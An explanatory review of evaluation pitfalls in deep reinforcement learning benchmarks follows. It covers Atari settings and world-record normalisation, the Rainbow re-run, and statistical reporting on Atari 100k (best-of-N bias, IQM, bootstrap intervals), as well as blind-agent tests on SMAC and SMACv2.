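**Lost lives.** In DQN and Rainbow, each training episode ended when the agent lost its first life, but test episodes ran until the game was over. Ending the episode at the first death helps the agent learn that dying is bad, because no more points can follow. The harm is harder to notice when play continues with the next life.

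Toromanoff and colleagues consider the hint an unfair advantage, but it may not always help. Machado and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which it lowered an agent's performance. They recommend ending episodes only at game over, both because of this result and because a general agent should need as little information about each game as possible.

**Action set.** The ALE can hide joystick actions that do nothing new in a particular game, which cuts the 18 actions to eight in Phoenix. A shorter list should help because the agent has fewer actions to try and wastes fewer random moves. Castro trained DQN with and without the reduced list, using five seeds, and found that the choice can have a large effect on its scores. The reduced list has also differed between ALE versions, which caused trouble for someone trying to reproduce a Breakout result.

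The episode-ending and action-set settings interact in Breakout, where the player has to press Fire after losing a life. An agent whose training episodes continue past that point must learn to do this, and Toromanoff and colleagues think it is harder to learn with 18 actions than with four. The wrappers in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL avoid the problem by pressing Fire for the agent at each reset.

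**Stickiness.** Sticky actions usually lower scores, and they lower them most for agents that rely on exact timing.

### World records as the 100% mark

Toromanoff and colleagues also changed the human reference from the DQN paper's games tester to world records from Twin Galaxies, a score-keeping site that had records for 58 of their 61 games. Random play is still 0%, but 100% now means matching the world record.

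On the usual human-normalised scale, the median is about 4,400% for the world records and about 200% for the published Rainbow. An agent can therefore score twice as high as the tester on this scale and still be far below the best human players.

The records' mean on the usual scale is 99,300%, but more than three quarters of that comes from Video Pinball, so the median is a better summary. The tester scored 17,668 in that game, hardly more than the 15,721 for random play, while the record is 89,218,328.

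The effect on individual games is easiest to see with Rainbow-IQN, an improved agent that Toromanoff and colleagues built by replacing one of Rainbow's components with IQN. The percentages below are calculated from their raw scores.

| Game | Usual human | World record | Rainbow-IQN | Usual scale | Record scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 864 | 175 | 600% | 20% |
| Q\*bert | 13,455 | 2,400,000 | 18,736 | 140% | 0.8% |
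| Space Invaders | 1,669 | 621,535 | 10,110 | 651% | 1.6% |
| Up N Down | 11,693 | 82,840 | 110,908 | 995% | 134% |

All four scores are "superhuman" by the usual standard. On the record scale, only the Up N Down score is superhuman, and the Q\*bert score is below 1%, which Toromanoff and colleagues classify as "failing".

World records also have weaknesses as a reference. A record is one player's best game, while the agent's score is an average over 100 episodes, so the comparison puts the agent at a disadvantage. In seven of the games, including Asterix and Seaquest, the record is 999,999 or 1,000,000. Those players probably reached the limit of the score counter, so the record understates how long they could have continued. For a few games, Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate the record score from another measure, such as the distance driven in Enduro.

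### What the re-run found

All the percentages in the next table are on the record scale, after 200 million frames of training.

| Agent | Episode cap | Median | Mean | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, as published | 30 minutes | 4.20% | 24.10% | 2 |
| Rainbow, re-run | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 0 |
| Rainbow, re-run | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 1 |
| Rainbow, re-run | none | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3 |
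| Rainbow-IQN | 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
| Rainbow-IQN | 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| Rainbow-IQN | none | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

With the same 30-minute cap, Rainbow's median fell by 1.59 percentage points, from 4.20% to 2.61%, when Toromanoff and colleagues followed the recommendations of Machado and colleagues. That drop is clearly similar in size to Rainbow's lead over DQN when both follow those recommendations, which is about 1.8 points, although the match is imperfect because the lead was measured with a five-minute cap. A new agent as good as Rainbow, trained under these stricter rules, would look much worse than the published Rainbow.

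The evidence about the cap is cleaner because each agent's three rows come from the same training and differ only in the time limit used for scoring. Removing the cap raised Rainbow's mean from 14.86% to 24.54%. The cap also affects comparisons between agents, since Rainbow with a 30-minute limit has the same median as Rainbow-IQN with a five-minute limit.

But the rise in the mean depends heavily on very few games. Rainbow was still gaining points in Atlantis and Defender when the 100 hours ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues treated those scores as infinite and counted each as 200% of the record. Together, the two games contribute 6.9 of the mean's 24.54 percentage points. If each had counted as 100%, the mean would be about 21%.

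Rainbow-IQN also survived indefinitely in Asteroids, where Rainbow scored below 1% of the record. Asteroids alone accounts for more than half of Rainbow-IQN's lead in the uncapped mean, but the result was repeatable. Rainbow-IQN survived indefinitely in all five training runs and Rainbow in none.

### Why the settings may not explain the whole drop

In their re-run, Toromanoff and colleagues added sticky actions, removed the life signal and made all 18 actions available. They also reported the average score during training, whereas the published result came from the best version of the network found along the way. Because they made these changes together, the re-run cannot show how much each one contributed to the fall from 4.20% to 2.61%.

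Toromanoff and colleagues also used different code. They started from an open-source copy of Rainbow and checked on some games that it matched the original under the original conditions. Adapting it to run on several machines then slightly changed how the agent chooses past experiences to learn from. They doubted that this mattered much, but they did not repeat the full set of games under the old conditions, which would have separated the effect of the code from the effect of the rules.

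Luck is a less likely explanation for the drop. Most games had only one training run, but on the 14 games with five runs, the median varied between runs by about 0.2 percentage points, roughly an eighth of the drop. Rainbow-IQN's lead over Rainbow is much less certain, because it is only 0.2 to 0.3 points. More runs would have been expensive. Aitchison and colleagues estimate that training Rainbow once on 57 games costs $10,670 to $35,759 in rented computing.

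DQN's results give some reason to suspect that the rules were not the only cause. When Machado and colleagues made the same changes for DQN, they saw a decline from the published scores in only three games, Breakout, Gopher and Pong. Rainbow may have depended more on the old conditions than DQN did, or the new code may have been a little weaker than the original.

Other researchers have also failed to match Rainbow's published scores. Aitchison and colleagues found a paper whose own Rainbow runs had a median of 147% on the usual scale, compared with 223% in the published results they had collected. That drop of about a third is close to the one Toromanoff and colleagues saw. Aitchison and colleagues suspect different environment settings, but note that scores for such agents also depend heavily on details of the code. Either way, a score copied from one paper can differ by a third from what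 the same algorithm earns when another team runs it.

### SABER's five-minute rule

SABER turns the 2018 recommendations into a fixed set of rules and replaces the episode cap with a rule that ends an episode after five minutes (18,000 frames) without reward. This stops hung episodes but still lets agents play for as many hours as the people who set the records.

The ALE's creators introduced the cap because a few games might otherwise never end. In Tennis, for example, an agent that mostly loses points may learn not to serve, which stalls the game. Under SABER, such an episode ends after five minutes with a score of zero. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that agents learn to do nothing in such games with or without a cap, so the cap distorts scores in every other game for no benefit.

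Their rule is better than a fixed cap for comparing strong agents, but it could cut off an agent that is making slow progress through a game with rare rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge. It also increases what agents can gain from exploits, because with no time limit, a bug like the blinking cubes in Q\*bert could produce a score large enough to dominate the mean.

SABER also does not fix the frame skip, an important setting. Toromanoff and colleagues used Rainbow's value of 4. Castro found that changing either the frame skip or the number of past frames the network sees can have a big effect on DQN's scores. Machado and colleagues had treated frame skip as part of the algorithm, since an agent's designer may reasonably decide how often it acts. But this means two agents can both comply with SABER while one makes four times as many decisions per second as the other.

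### Later agents and the word "superhuman"

In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human reference in all 57 games of the standard set. Aitchison and colleagues report that its median on the usual scale is 1,975%. Fan (2021) argues in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* that this is still not superhuman play. On the record scale, Agent57's mean is 125.92%, compared with 154.27% for GDI-H³, an agent Fan had helped to develop.

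A few enormous scores can lift an agent's mean above 100% even when it falls short of most records. Counting the records it has beaten avoids this problem. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its agent beat the record in 24 of 57 games after a billion frames of training, although its mean on the usual scale was 10,077.52%, about a hundred times the human reference.

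Fan also objects to the amount of practice these agents need. Agent57 trained on about 100 billion frames, equivalent to more than 52 years of continuous play. The agent from Fan and colleagues used a hundredth of that, or about six months. No human record-holder has practised continuously for 52 years, so a claim that an agent outplays people should arguably include how quickly it learned. That is reasonable for claims about learning ability, but it doesn't affect the comparison of final scores.

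The choice of reference can change which agent ranks first when scores are combined over many games. Fan reports that MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans ahead with a learned model of the game, has a much higher median than GDI-H³ on the usual scale but a lower one on the record scale. Changing the reference rescales each game's scores by a different amount, so the game at each agent's median can change.

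In the typical game, Rainbow scores higher than the human tester from 2015 but gets about 3% of the way from random play to the record set by the best player known. Calling an agent superhuman therefore means very little without naming the human and the time limit.

### One game, several mathematical problems

Castro's 2025 paper gives a more general account of why these settings matter. Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning algorithm in terms of a *Markov decision process*, a mathematical model of a task:

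$$\mathcal{M} = \langle X, A, \rho_0, R, P \rangle$$

Here $X$ is the set of possible states, $A$ is the set of actions, $\rho_0$ gives the chance of starting in each state, $R$ gives the rewards, and $P$ gives the chance of moving from one state to another after an action. The paper then reports a score for "Breakout", but the name of the game does not determine all five parts. The frame skip and the number of past frames affect what the agent treats as a state, the reduced action list changes $A$, and random no-ops change $\rho_0$. Sticky actions and the rule about lost lives both change $P$. Two teams can therefore run the same algorithm on the same game but solve different problems. Castro calls this mismatch the formalism-implementation gap.

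The agent may be trained on a different objective from the one in the results table. Reward clipping, for example, changes $R$. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row lead to one large reward of 300 points, which clipping reduces to 1. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agents learned to avoid strikes and spares and knock the pins down one at a time, because many small rewards were worth more after clipping. Rainbow-IQN averaged 30 points, against 23 for random play, and this low score reflects the clipped reward as well as how well the agent learned.

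Castro notes a similar mismatch between training and scoring in how much later rewards count. During training, most agents multiply each reward by a discount factor for every decision that comes before it, so later rewards count less. With a common factor of 0.99 and 15 decisions a second, a point half a minute away counts for about 1% of a point now. The published score counts every point in full, even after 30 minutes of play. Castro does not think this is necessarily wrong, since it can serve as a kind of test, but he wants papers to state the discounts used in both training and scoring.

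He also recommends that researchers report how each part of the mathematical problem maps onto their code, how long they trained and why, and which games they used for tuning and for testing. He suggests publishing the code, naming the exact versions of software libraries, and studying individual games more closely while relying less on a single average.

Toromanoff and colleagues wanted everybody to use the same rules, whereas Castro says he does not mean to prescribe settings. There are good reasons not to, since a study of memory may need fewer past frames and a study of exploration may need a different time limit. Disclosing settings lets a reader see that two scores are not comparable, but somebody still has to run both agents under the same conditions to compare them.

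The current ALE does not meet all of those conditions by default. It uses sticky actions as SABER does but keeps the 30-minute cap and the reduced action list, and the software library built on top of it determines what happens when the agent loses a life. A researcher who changes nothing will therefore produce scores that match neither SABER nor the published Rainbow results.

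## Atari 100k: gains that came from how results were reported

The Rainbow re-run could not isolate the effect of reporting an average score instead of the best network's score. Two years later, researchers measured this effect separately on Atari 100k, a benchmark with very short training. They found that the choice of score could affect results more than the difference between two algorithms.

### Two hours of practice

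Atari 100k tests what an agent can learn from about as much practice as a person would need to play reasonably well. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes a benchmark of 26 games in which the agent makes 100,000 decisions per game, equal to 400,000 frames or 1.85 hours of play. The standard Atari benchmark allows 500 times as many frames. With so little experience, an agent's score depends heavily on luck, because an agent that happens to find a reward early has more time to learn from it than one that finds it late.

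To separate luck from skill, researchers have to train each algorithm many times, and few did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) cites 18 earlier papers with Atari 100k results. Six used three runs, nine used five, and only three used ten or more. Researchers usually limit the number of runs because training takes so much computing time. On the standard benchmark, five runs on 50 or more games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor.

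Limited compute is a weaker reason for doing only a few runs on Atari 100k than on standard Atari. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the DreamerV3 agent, lists 7.7 processor-days for a standard Atari run and 0.1 for an Atari 100k run. At that rate, five runs on each of the 26 games take 13 processor-days and 100 runs on each take 260, which is a lot of compute but within reach of a large laboratory.

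Small samples were also standard across the field. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes an earlier review in which every deep reinforcement learning paper used five seeds or fewer, and adds that some papers averaged only their best runs. The same review split ten runs of one algorithm into two groups of five, and the two average learning curves could look as if they came from different algorithms.

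### A hundred runs per algorithm

Agarwal and colleagues trained five well-known algorithms 100 times on each of the 26 games and scored each trained network over 100 further episodes. They then repeatedly drew small samples from the 100 runs to see what a paper with only five or ten runs might have reported.

The baseline is DER, a version of Rainbow retuned for short training. According to Castro, the researchers who introduced Atari 100k reported that their own method, SimPLe, beat Rainbow, and DER came about when others showed that Rainbow was stronger if tuned properly. OTR is another retuned Rainbow. The other three algorithms change how the network learns from the screen: CURL trains it to recognise altered copies of the same image, DrQ shifts the images slightly, and SPR trains it to predict its own future internal representations.

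The table gives median human-normalised scores. The published values are those listed in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (2020), which introduced SPR. The re-run values come from plots by Agarwal and colleagues and are approximate.

| Algorithm | Runs in the original paper | Published median | Median in the re-run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DER | 5 | 16.1% | 18–20% |
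| CURL | 20 | 17.5% | 10–11% |
| OTR | 5 | 20.4% | 12–13% |
| DrQ | 5 | 26.8% | 27–30% |
| SPR | 10 | 41.5% | 35–39% |

DER ranked last by the published figures but third in the re-run, well ahead of OTR and CURL. SPR stayed first, but its lead over DrQ shrank from about 15 percentage points to 8. The DrQ row makes the original paper's result look better than it should, because Agarwal and colleagues used the standard Atari test settings for it, while DrQ's own code used different ones. Agarwal and Castro's summary of the work, *RLiable* (2021), lists DrQ, CURL and SPR among the algorithms whose published medians were too high.

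The re-run medians are ranges partly because a median over games is biased when there are few runs. SPR's expected median differs by 3 percentage points between 5 runs and 100 runs, which is more than a third of its real lead over DrQ. The size and direction of this bias vary by algorithm, so it does not cancel out in a comparison.

Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a reliable median on this benchmark requires 50 to 100 runs. They also raised SPR's scores by a fixed percentage and checked how many runs it took to tell the raised scores from the originals. Detecting a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and detecting a 10% improvement took 100. Even with no improvement, two sets of 100 runs could differ by 20%.

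*CURL* (2020) reported a median of 17.5% against DER's 16.1% and counted improvements in 19 of 26 games. Its median was about 70% too high, and luck alone is a poor explanation because the paper had more runs than any of the others. An earlier CURL median, based on three runs, was even higher at 24.8%, according to *Image Augmentation Is All You Need* (2020), the DrQ paper.

### The best of ten evaluations

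Agarwal and colleagues traced much of the discrepancy to the choice of which score to report. CURL's published result used the best of ten evaluations, while most papers reported performance at the end of training. When they applied CURL's rule to DER, DER's scores rose far above CURL's published scores. The apparent improvement over DER therefore came from the rule. Even without the rule, DER's re-run median is higher than the published CURL figure.

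*SUNRISE* (2020) combined several agents into an ensemble and reported large gains, such as 15,700 points in BattleZone against 7,833 for its Rainbow baseline. It used the best of eight configurations for each game. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER the same way, much of SUNRISE's lead over DER disappeared.

Taking the best of several scores inflates the result even when nothing about the agent has changed. Suppose an imaginary agent averages 100 points, but a short evaluation is equally likely to give 80, 100 or 120. With two evaluations there are nine equally likely pairs. The higher score is 80 in one of them, 100 in three and 120 in five, so the expected best score is

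$$\frac{1 \times 80 + 3 \times 100 + 5 \times 120}{9} \approx 108.9$$

With more evaluations, the best score gets closer to 120:

| Evaluations | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 108.9 |
| 3 | 113.3 |
| 5 | 117.3 |
| 10 | 119.7 |

If an agent is equally likely to score 80, 100 or 120 on each evaluation, reporting the best of ten makes it appear almost 20% better than its average of 100, even though it has learned nothing between evaluations. If the possible scores were 60, 100 and 140 instead, the best of ten would average about 139, so this reporting rule favours agents with noisier scores. Repeating the training does not remove the bias. With the original scores, if 20 runs each report their best of ten, there is a 70% chance that all of them report exactly 120.

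Machado and colleagues' remedy for this statistical bias is to choose the best network first and then test it again in fresh episodes. In the example, the second test would average 100. Real networks change during training, so the chosen one may be better than the rest, and a second test preserves that advantage. But it doesn't measure how the agent performed before or after that point in training.

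### Centipede: a high score that did not last

For example, Machado and colleagues plotted the learning curves of DQN and Sarsa(λ), the older method with hand-designed features, on the Atari game Centipede. Sarsa(λ) reached a high score early in training, then became unstable and lost the successful policy. DQN's best score was much lower, but its performance was more stable, though not perfectly so.

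A table of best scores would put Sarsa(λ) far ahead and would not show the collapse. The area under the learning curve, which amounts to the average score over all of training, would also favour Sarsa(λ) because its early scores were so high. Machado and colleagues instead recommend averaging scores over the last episodes of training. They averaged the last 100 episodes and reported the result after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames, so that readers could see an agent's scores rise and fall. The agent has no separate test phase and has to play well while it is still learning.

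Somebody who wants a working Centipede player could reasonably object that they can save the best Sarsa(λ) network and ignore the later collapse. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) found that in simulated control tasks, both common choices, the final network and the best one in periodic evaluations, could fall considerably short of the best network produced during training. They recommend choosing a network in a separate validation step with a fixed computing budget.

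The two recommendations differ because Machado and colleagues want to know whether an algorithm keeps improving as it gains experience, while Echevarrieta and colleagues want to get the best available player out of a training run. Either rule can support a fair comparison if researchers apply it to every agent, but CURL's best-of-ten score was compared with DER's ordinary score.

The choice of summary measure can change a ranking even when researchers apply it consistently. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) averages results over the final 10% of training. Using the area under the curve instead reversed the order of IQN and Rainbow.

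### Interquartile means, intervals and profiles

Since few groups can afford 100 runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend statistics that make better use of a handful. Suppose an agent trains twice on each of four imaginary games and gets these human-normalised scores, where 1 is the human reference:

| Game | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
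| C | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| D | 1.1 | 9.0 | 5.05 |

The mean is 1.5, which suggests an agent well above human level, but most of it comes from one run of game D. The median of the four averages is 0.425, halfway between games B and C, and would not change if the agent scored zero in both runs of game A. With 26 games, the 12 lowest scores could all drop to zero without changing the median.

The *interquartile mean* (IQM) pools the scores from all runs and games, discards the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and averages the rest. In this example, it discards 0.0, 0.1, 1.1 and 9.0, and the average of the remaining four scores is 0.45. If the lucky run of game D had scored 1.2 instead of 9.0, the mean would have fallen to about 0.53, but the IQM would still have been 0.45.

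Real results contain outliers of this kind. *MHWA* (2026) reports three runs on each of 14 Atari games. The Atlantis runs scored 673,156, 1,078,588 and 3,320,456 points, or roughly 41, 66 and 204 on the human-normalized scale, where 1 is the human reference. An ordinary mean across the games would mostly measure luck in Atlantis, but the IQM drops all three scores.

*Stratified bootstrap* intervals estimate how much the result might change with new runs. For each game, a program randomly draws as many scores as there were runs, with replacement, so it may pick the same run twice. In the example, it might draw 9.0 twice for game D, or 1.1 twice. It then calculates the IQM of the drawn scores from all games and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of these IQMs. For *MHWA*, it runs from 0.736 to 1.031 around an IQM of 0.884, so three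 runs were too few to settle whether the agent was above or below the human reference by this measure.

A *performance profile* shows what a single average leaves out. For every possible threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of runs that scored higher:

$$\hat{F}(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau]$$

Here $M$ is the number of games, $N$ is the number of runs per game, and $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run $n$ on game $m$. The term in the sum is 1 if that score exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. In the example, two of the eight runs beat the human reference, so the profile at $\tau = 1$ is 25%. An agent is better across the whole range if its curve lies above the other agent's at every threshold. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on whether the reader cares more about games where the agents score low or games where they score high.

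Agarwal and colleagues also estimate the probability that one algorithm beats another on a randomly chosen task, where 50% means that neither is more likely to win. On Procgen, a set of games with generated levels, some algorithms claimed as improvements had only a 50–70% chance of beating the ones they were compared with.

### What better statistics cannot repair

Intervals from very few runs can be too narrow, as Agarwal and colleagues found for three runs of DER. *Position* (2024), a paper on the limits of benchmarking, reaches the much more pessimistic conclusion that bootstrap intervals need at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and environment. That figure may not apply to the IQM on Atari 100k, because the paper tested several algorithms and several ways of weighting environments, but it is a good reason to distrust an interval from three runs.

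*CRAX* (2026) shows how a small sample can mislead. It trained agents with 20 seeds on eight simulated control tasks. The interval typically extended about 90% of the mean in either direction with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. On two of the tasks, though, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree.

An interval around an average also gives little idea of how a single run will turn out. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO 100 times on a pendulum swing-up task, and 30% of the runs failed. More runs would narrow the interval without making failures less common. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend also reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs.

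None of these tools shows whether the scores measure the right thing. In the best-of-ten example, 20 runs would usually all have a reported score of 120, so the bootstrap interval would have zero width around a score 20 points too high. The IQM discards extreme scores, which gives some protection against an exploit like the blinking cubes in Q\*bert, but the entry for Q\*bert itself would still be wrong. The IQM would also discard a real breakthrough in one very hard game. If two agents played with different episode caps, or only one of them faced sticky actions, a narrow interval would make an unfair comparison look more convincing.

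### Reporting in 2025 and 2026

Nobody appears to have counted how many recent papers follow these recommendations. The closest evidence is a judgement in *World Models* (2026), a survey of agents that learn to predict how their environment will respond, that many papers in that area still report only a mean or median, without intervals. Elsewhere in the field, the new statistics are well established. Tanaka and Mahmood call the bootstrapped IQM interval one of the most popular measures of uncertainty, and *CIG* (2026), which used five seeds, describes it as "the community accepted way" to obtain statistically significant results.

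Reporting varies widely between papers. *From Observations to Events* (2026) uses nearly everything Agarwal and colleagues recommend for Atari 100k, including performance profiles and the probability of improvement. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports an IQM but describes its sample only as "multiple random seeds", so readers cannot judge how reliable the figure is. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling* compares means and medians over five seeds.

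Best-score reporting also persists. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), standard protocols often select the best network from training and retest it. Its own table averages the last three evaluations, which should give lower scores, and the paper warns readers about the difference.

Many comparisons still mix new runs with copied numbers. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces a learning method of that name, gives 95% intervals over five seeds for every agent in its Atari 100k table except DreamerV3, whose scores it copies from the original paper as single values. DreamerV3's mean is 1.25 and the new method's is 0.93, but the table doesn't show the uncertainty in DreamerV3's mean. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) likewise plots the spread of its own five runs against published averages for an older method, MeanQ. Copying is particularly risky on Atari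 100k because, according to the DreamerV3 paper, earlier work on the benchmark used various environment settings.

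## StarCraft battles and text adventures played blind

More training runs make a score more precise, but they don't show whether the agent had to look at the game to earn it. Researchers can test this by hiding the observation, retraining the agent and comparing the two scores. One group did this with StarCraft II battles and another with text adventures such as Zork. The groups hid different information, so their results support different conclusions.

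### Small battles with fixed armies

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) turned battles from the strategy game StarCraft II into SMAC, a benchmark for teams of cooperating agents. A separate agent controls each soldier on one side, and the game's own scripted AI controls the other side. Each agent can see only within a radius of 9 and attack only within a radius of 6. The team wins if it kills every enemy before time runs out, and its score is the percentage of battles it wins.

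SMAC has 14 maps, named after the armies. In 2s3z, for example, each side has two Stalkers and three Zealots, while in 5m_vs_6m five Marines face six. The harder maps require tactics such as retreating while shooting so that the enemy never catches up.

Every battle on a given SMAC map starts with the same armies in the same positions. Researchers still believed that SMAC had enough randomness to test how agents cope with it. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) listed this randomness as a feature of the benchmark, because the enemy's behavior varies between runs.

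### Winning with only a clock

*SMACv2* (Ellis, Moalla and colleagues, 2022) used two leading algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX, to test whether that variation mattered. MAPPO is a version of PPO for teams. In QMIX, which extends DQN, each agent estimates the value of its own actions, and another network combines these estimates into a value for the whole team. The sighted agents received the usual observation and the time step, while the blind agents received only the time step and a number identifying each agent.

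Ellis and colleagues plotted the win rates as learning curves, and the last column of the table summarises their written description of them. The two percentage columns come from Samvelyan and colleagues and show how hard each map was in 2019, one for sighted QMIX and the other for a simple rule that makes the whole team attack the nearest enemy. By 2022, sighted agents won nearly every battle on most maps.

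| Map | Agents' army | Enemy army | Simple rule, 2019 | Sighted QMIX, 2019 | Blind agents, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z | 2 Stalkers, 3 Zealots | same | 90% | 99% | MAPPO as good as sighted |
| 1c3s5z | 1 Colossus, 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | same | 81% | 97% | MAPPO as good as sighted |
| bane_vs_bane | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | same | 43% | 85% | MAPPO as good as sighted |
| 3s5z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | same | 42% | 97% | MAPPO as good as sighted |
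| MMM2 | 1 Medivac, 2 Marauders, 7 Marines | 1 Medivac, 3 Marauders, 8 Marines | 0% | 69% | QMIX does well |
| 2c_vs_64zg | 2 Colossi | 64 Zerglings | 0% | 58% | QMIX does well, MAPPO learns nothing |
| 27m_vs_30m | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 0% | 49% | Both win often, but much less than sighted |
| 8m_vs_9m | 8 Marines | 9 Marines | not listed | not listed | Both win often, but much less than sighted |
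| 5m_vs_6m | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | 0% | 70% | No good policy |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | 3 Stalkers, 6 Zealots | 0% | 2% | No good policy |
| 6h_vs_8z | 6 Hydralisks | 8 Zealots | 0% | 3% | No good policy |
| corridor | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 0% | 1% | No good policy |

The 2019 QMIX percentages slightly overstate the agents' performance because Samvelyan and colleagues reported the best of about 25 evaluations. They tested their agents every 10,000 steps and reported the highest median from the last 250,000 steps.

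Blind MAPPO matched sighted MAPPO on four maps, all with equal armies. The simple rule also did best on these four maps in 2019. A crude tactic often wins there, so a fixed sequence of moves can succeed even if the enemy varies a little. On the last four maps in the table, neither algorithm learned to play well blind.

The blind agents did get one other piece of information, SMAC's list of the actions each agent can currently take. Attacking a particular enemy is on the list only when that enemy is within range, so an agent can always favour attacking and open fire as soon as an enemy comes close enough. Ellis and colleagues describe this behaviour when discussing a later extension of the benchmark, the only setting where they removed the list. The blind policies were therefore not strictly open-loop, and some of their wins may have depended on the list.

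In a second experiment, Ellis and colleagues recorded thousands of battles by trained, sighted QMIX agents, then trained another network to predict the value QMIX gave each situation. When the whole observation was hidden from this network, its prediction error was 5–10% of the average value for most of a battle and peaked at about 15%. Even on corridor, where blind agents could not learn to win, the overall error was 7.8%, compared with 3.7% when nothing was hidden.

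The time step predicted the sighted agents' values so well that their battles must have followed much the same course each time. But predicting a value is easier than choosing an action, because the value includes all the reward still to come, and the best action may be worth only a few per cent more than the next best. A sighted agent could still need its observation to choose between them.

### New armies in new places

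Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 to make memorised sequences useless, so the software draws a new army before each battle. According to WhiRL, the Oxford research group behind both benchmarks, each Terran unit, for example, has a 45% chance of being a Marine, 45% of being a Marauder and 10% of being a Medivac, which heals the others. When the armies are the same size, both sides get the same mix.

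The software also draws new starting positions. By default, half the battles start with the team scattered across one side of the map and the enemy in mirror-image positions. In the other half, the team starts in the middle, surrounded by enemies. Finally, sight and attack ranges now vary by soldier type and are taken from StarCraft II, though no attack range is below 2.

Random armies can create new exploits. Banelings explode, so WhiRL keeps them rare. When there are too many, the agents learn to hide in a corner and wait for the enemies to blow themselves up.

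On SMACv2, blind MAPPO failed to learn a good policy on any map in 10 million training steps. The maps with equal armies give the clearest evidence that sight now matters, because sighted agents won roughly half their battles there. When 20 agents faced 23 enemies, sighted agents rarely won either, so the blind agents' failure there is little evidence that sight matters.

The repeat test left out blind QMIX, which had done well on 2c_vs_64zg, a map where blind MAPPO learned nothing. Still, any fixed sequence of actions seems unlikely to suit armies and positions drawn at random, and the value-prediction experiment supports this. Hiding everything raised the error by at least 12 percentage points on the SMACv2 maps tested, compared with at most 7 on the original maps.

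SMAC was built to test cooperation under uncertainty, but agents can need to see the enemy without needing to cooperate. They see further than they can shoot, so each can usually find a target without its teammates' help. Ellis and colleagues therefore added a harder version that hides each enemy from every agent except the first to spot it. Agents struggled to reach even modest win rates under this rule, but came close to solving some of the same maps when every agent could see all enemies within range.

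*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey et al., 2026) looked for signs that agents need their teammates' information in SMAX, a faster imitation of SMAC. It measured whether one agent's observations and past actions helped predict a teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate had seen and done. They did on six of nine maps in the original style and two of three in the SMACv2 style, or 67% of each. The SMACv2 redesign may therefore have made little difference to how much agents depend on their teammates' information, although three maps are too few to be confident.

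SMACv2 also keeps the same scripted opponent, whose habits an agent can learn to exploit. SMAC-Hard, which *MARPO* (2025) uses, varies the opponent's strategy. Another variant, MessySMAC, from *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023), randomises the start of each battle and randomly flips the sign of some observed values.

### Which StarCraft, and which SMAC?

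StarCraft II's publisher, Blizzard, has updated the game many times, whereas an Atari cartridge never changes. WhiRL warns in its *SMAC* documentation that performance is "not always comparable between versions", and notes that the 2019 results came from version 4.6.2, not 4.10. WhiRL also published the data from its 2019 training runs, but now tells researchers not to compare them with runs on the current version. It gives a similar warning for SMACv2. None of the warnings includes the size of these differences.

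If a researcher tests a new agent on StarCraft II version 4.10 and compares its result with QMIX's 2019 score for MMM2, the change in game version could account for some or all of any improvement.

Imitations of SMAC add to the confusion by reusing its map names. *SMAClite*, for example, makes every shot do damage instantly and removes the short delay before a StarCraft II soldier attacks. A retreating soldier may therefore survive in one program and die in the other.

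Recent papers test on different versions of SMAC. *MASTARS* (2026), *GRASP* (2026) and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use both SMAC and SMACv2. *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMACv2, and *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMACv2 and other SMAC variants.

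Researchers still use the old maps partly because they want to compare their results with earlier ones. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) gives this reason for choosing five SMAC maps and three SMACv2 maps. The SMAC maps include 2s3z and 2c_vs_64zg, on which blind agents did well.

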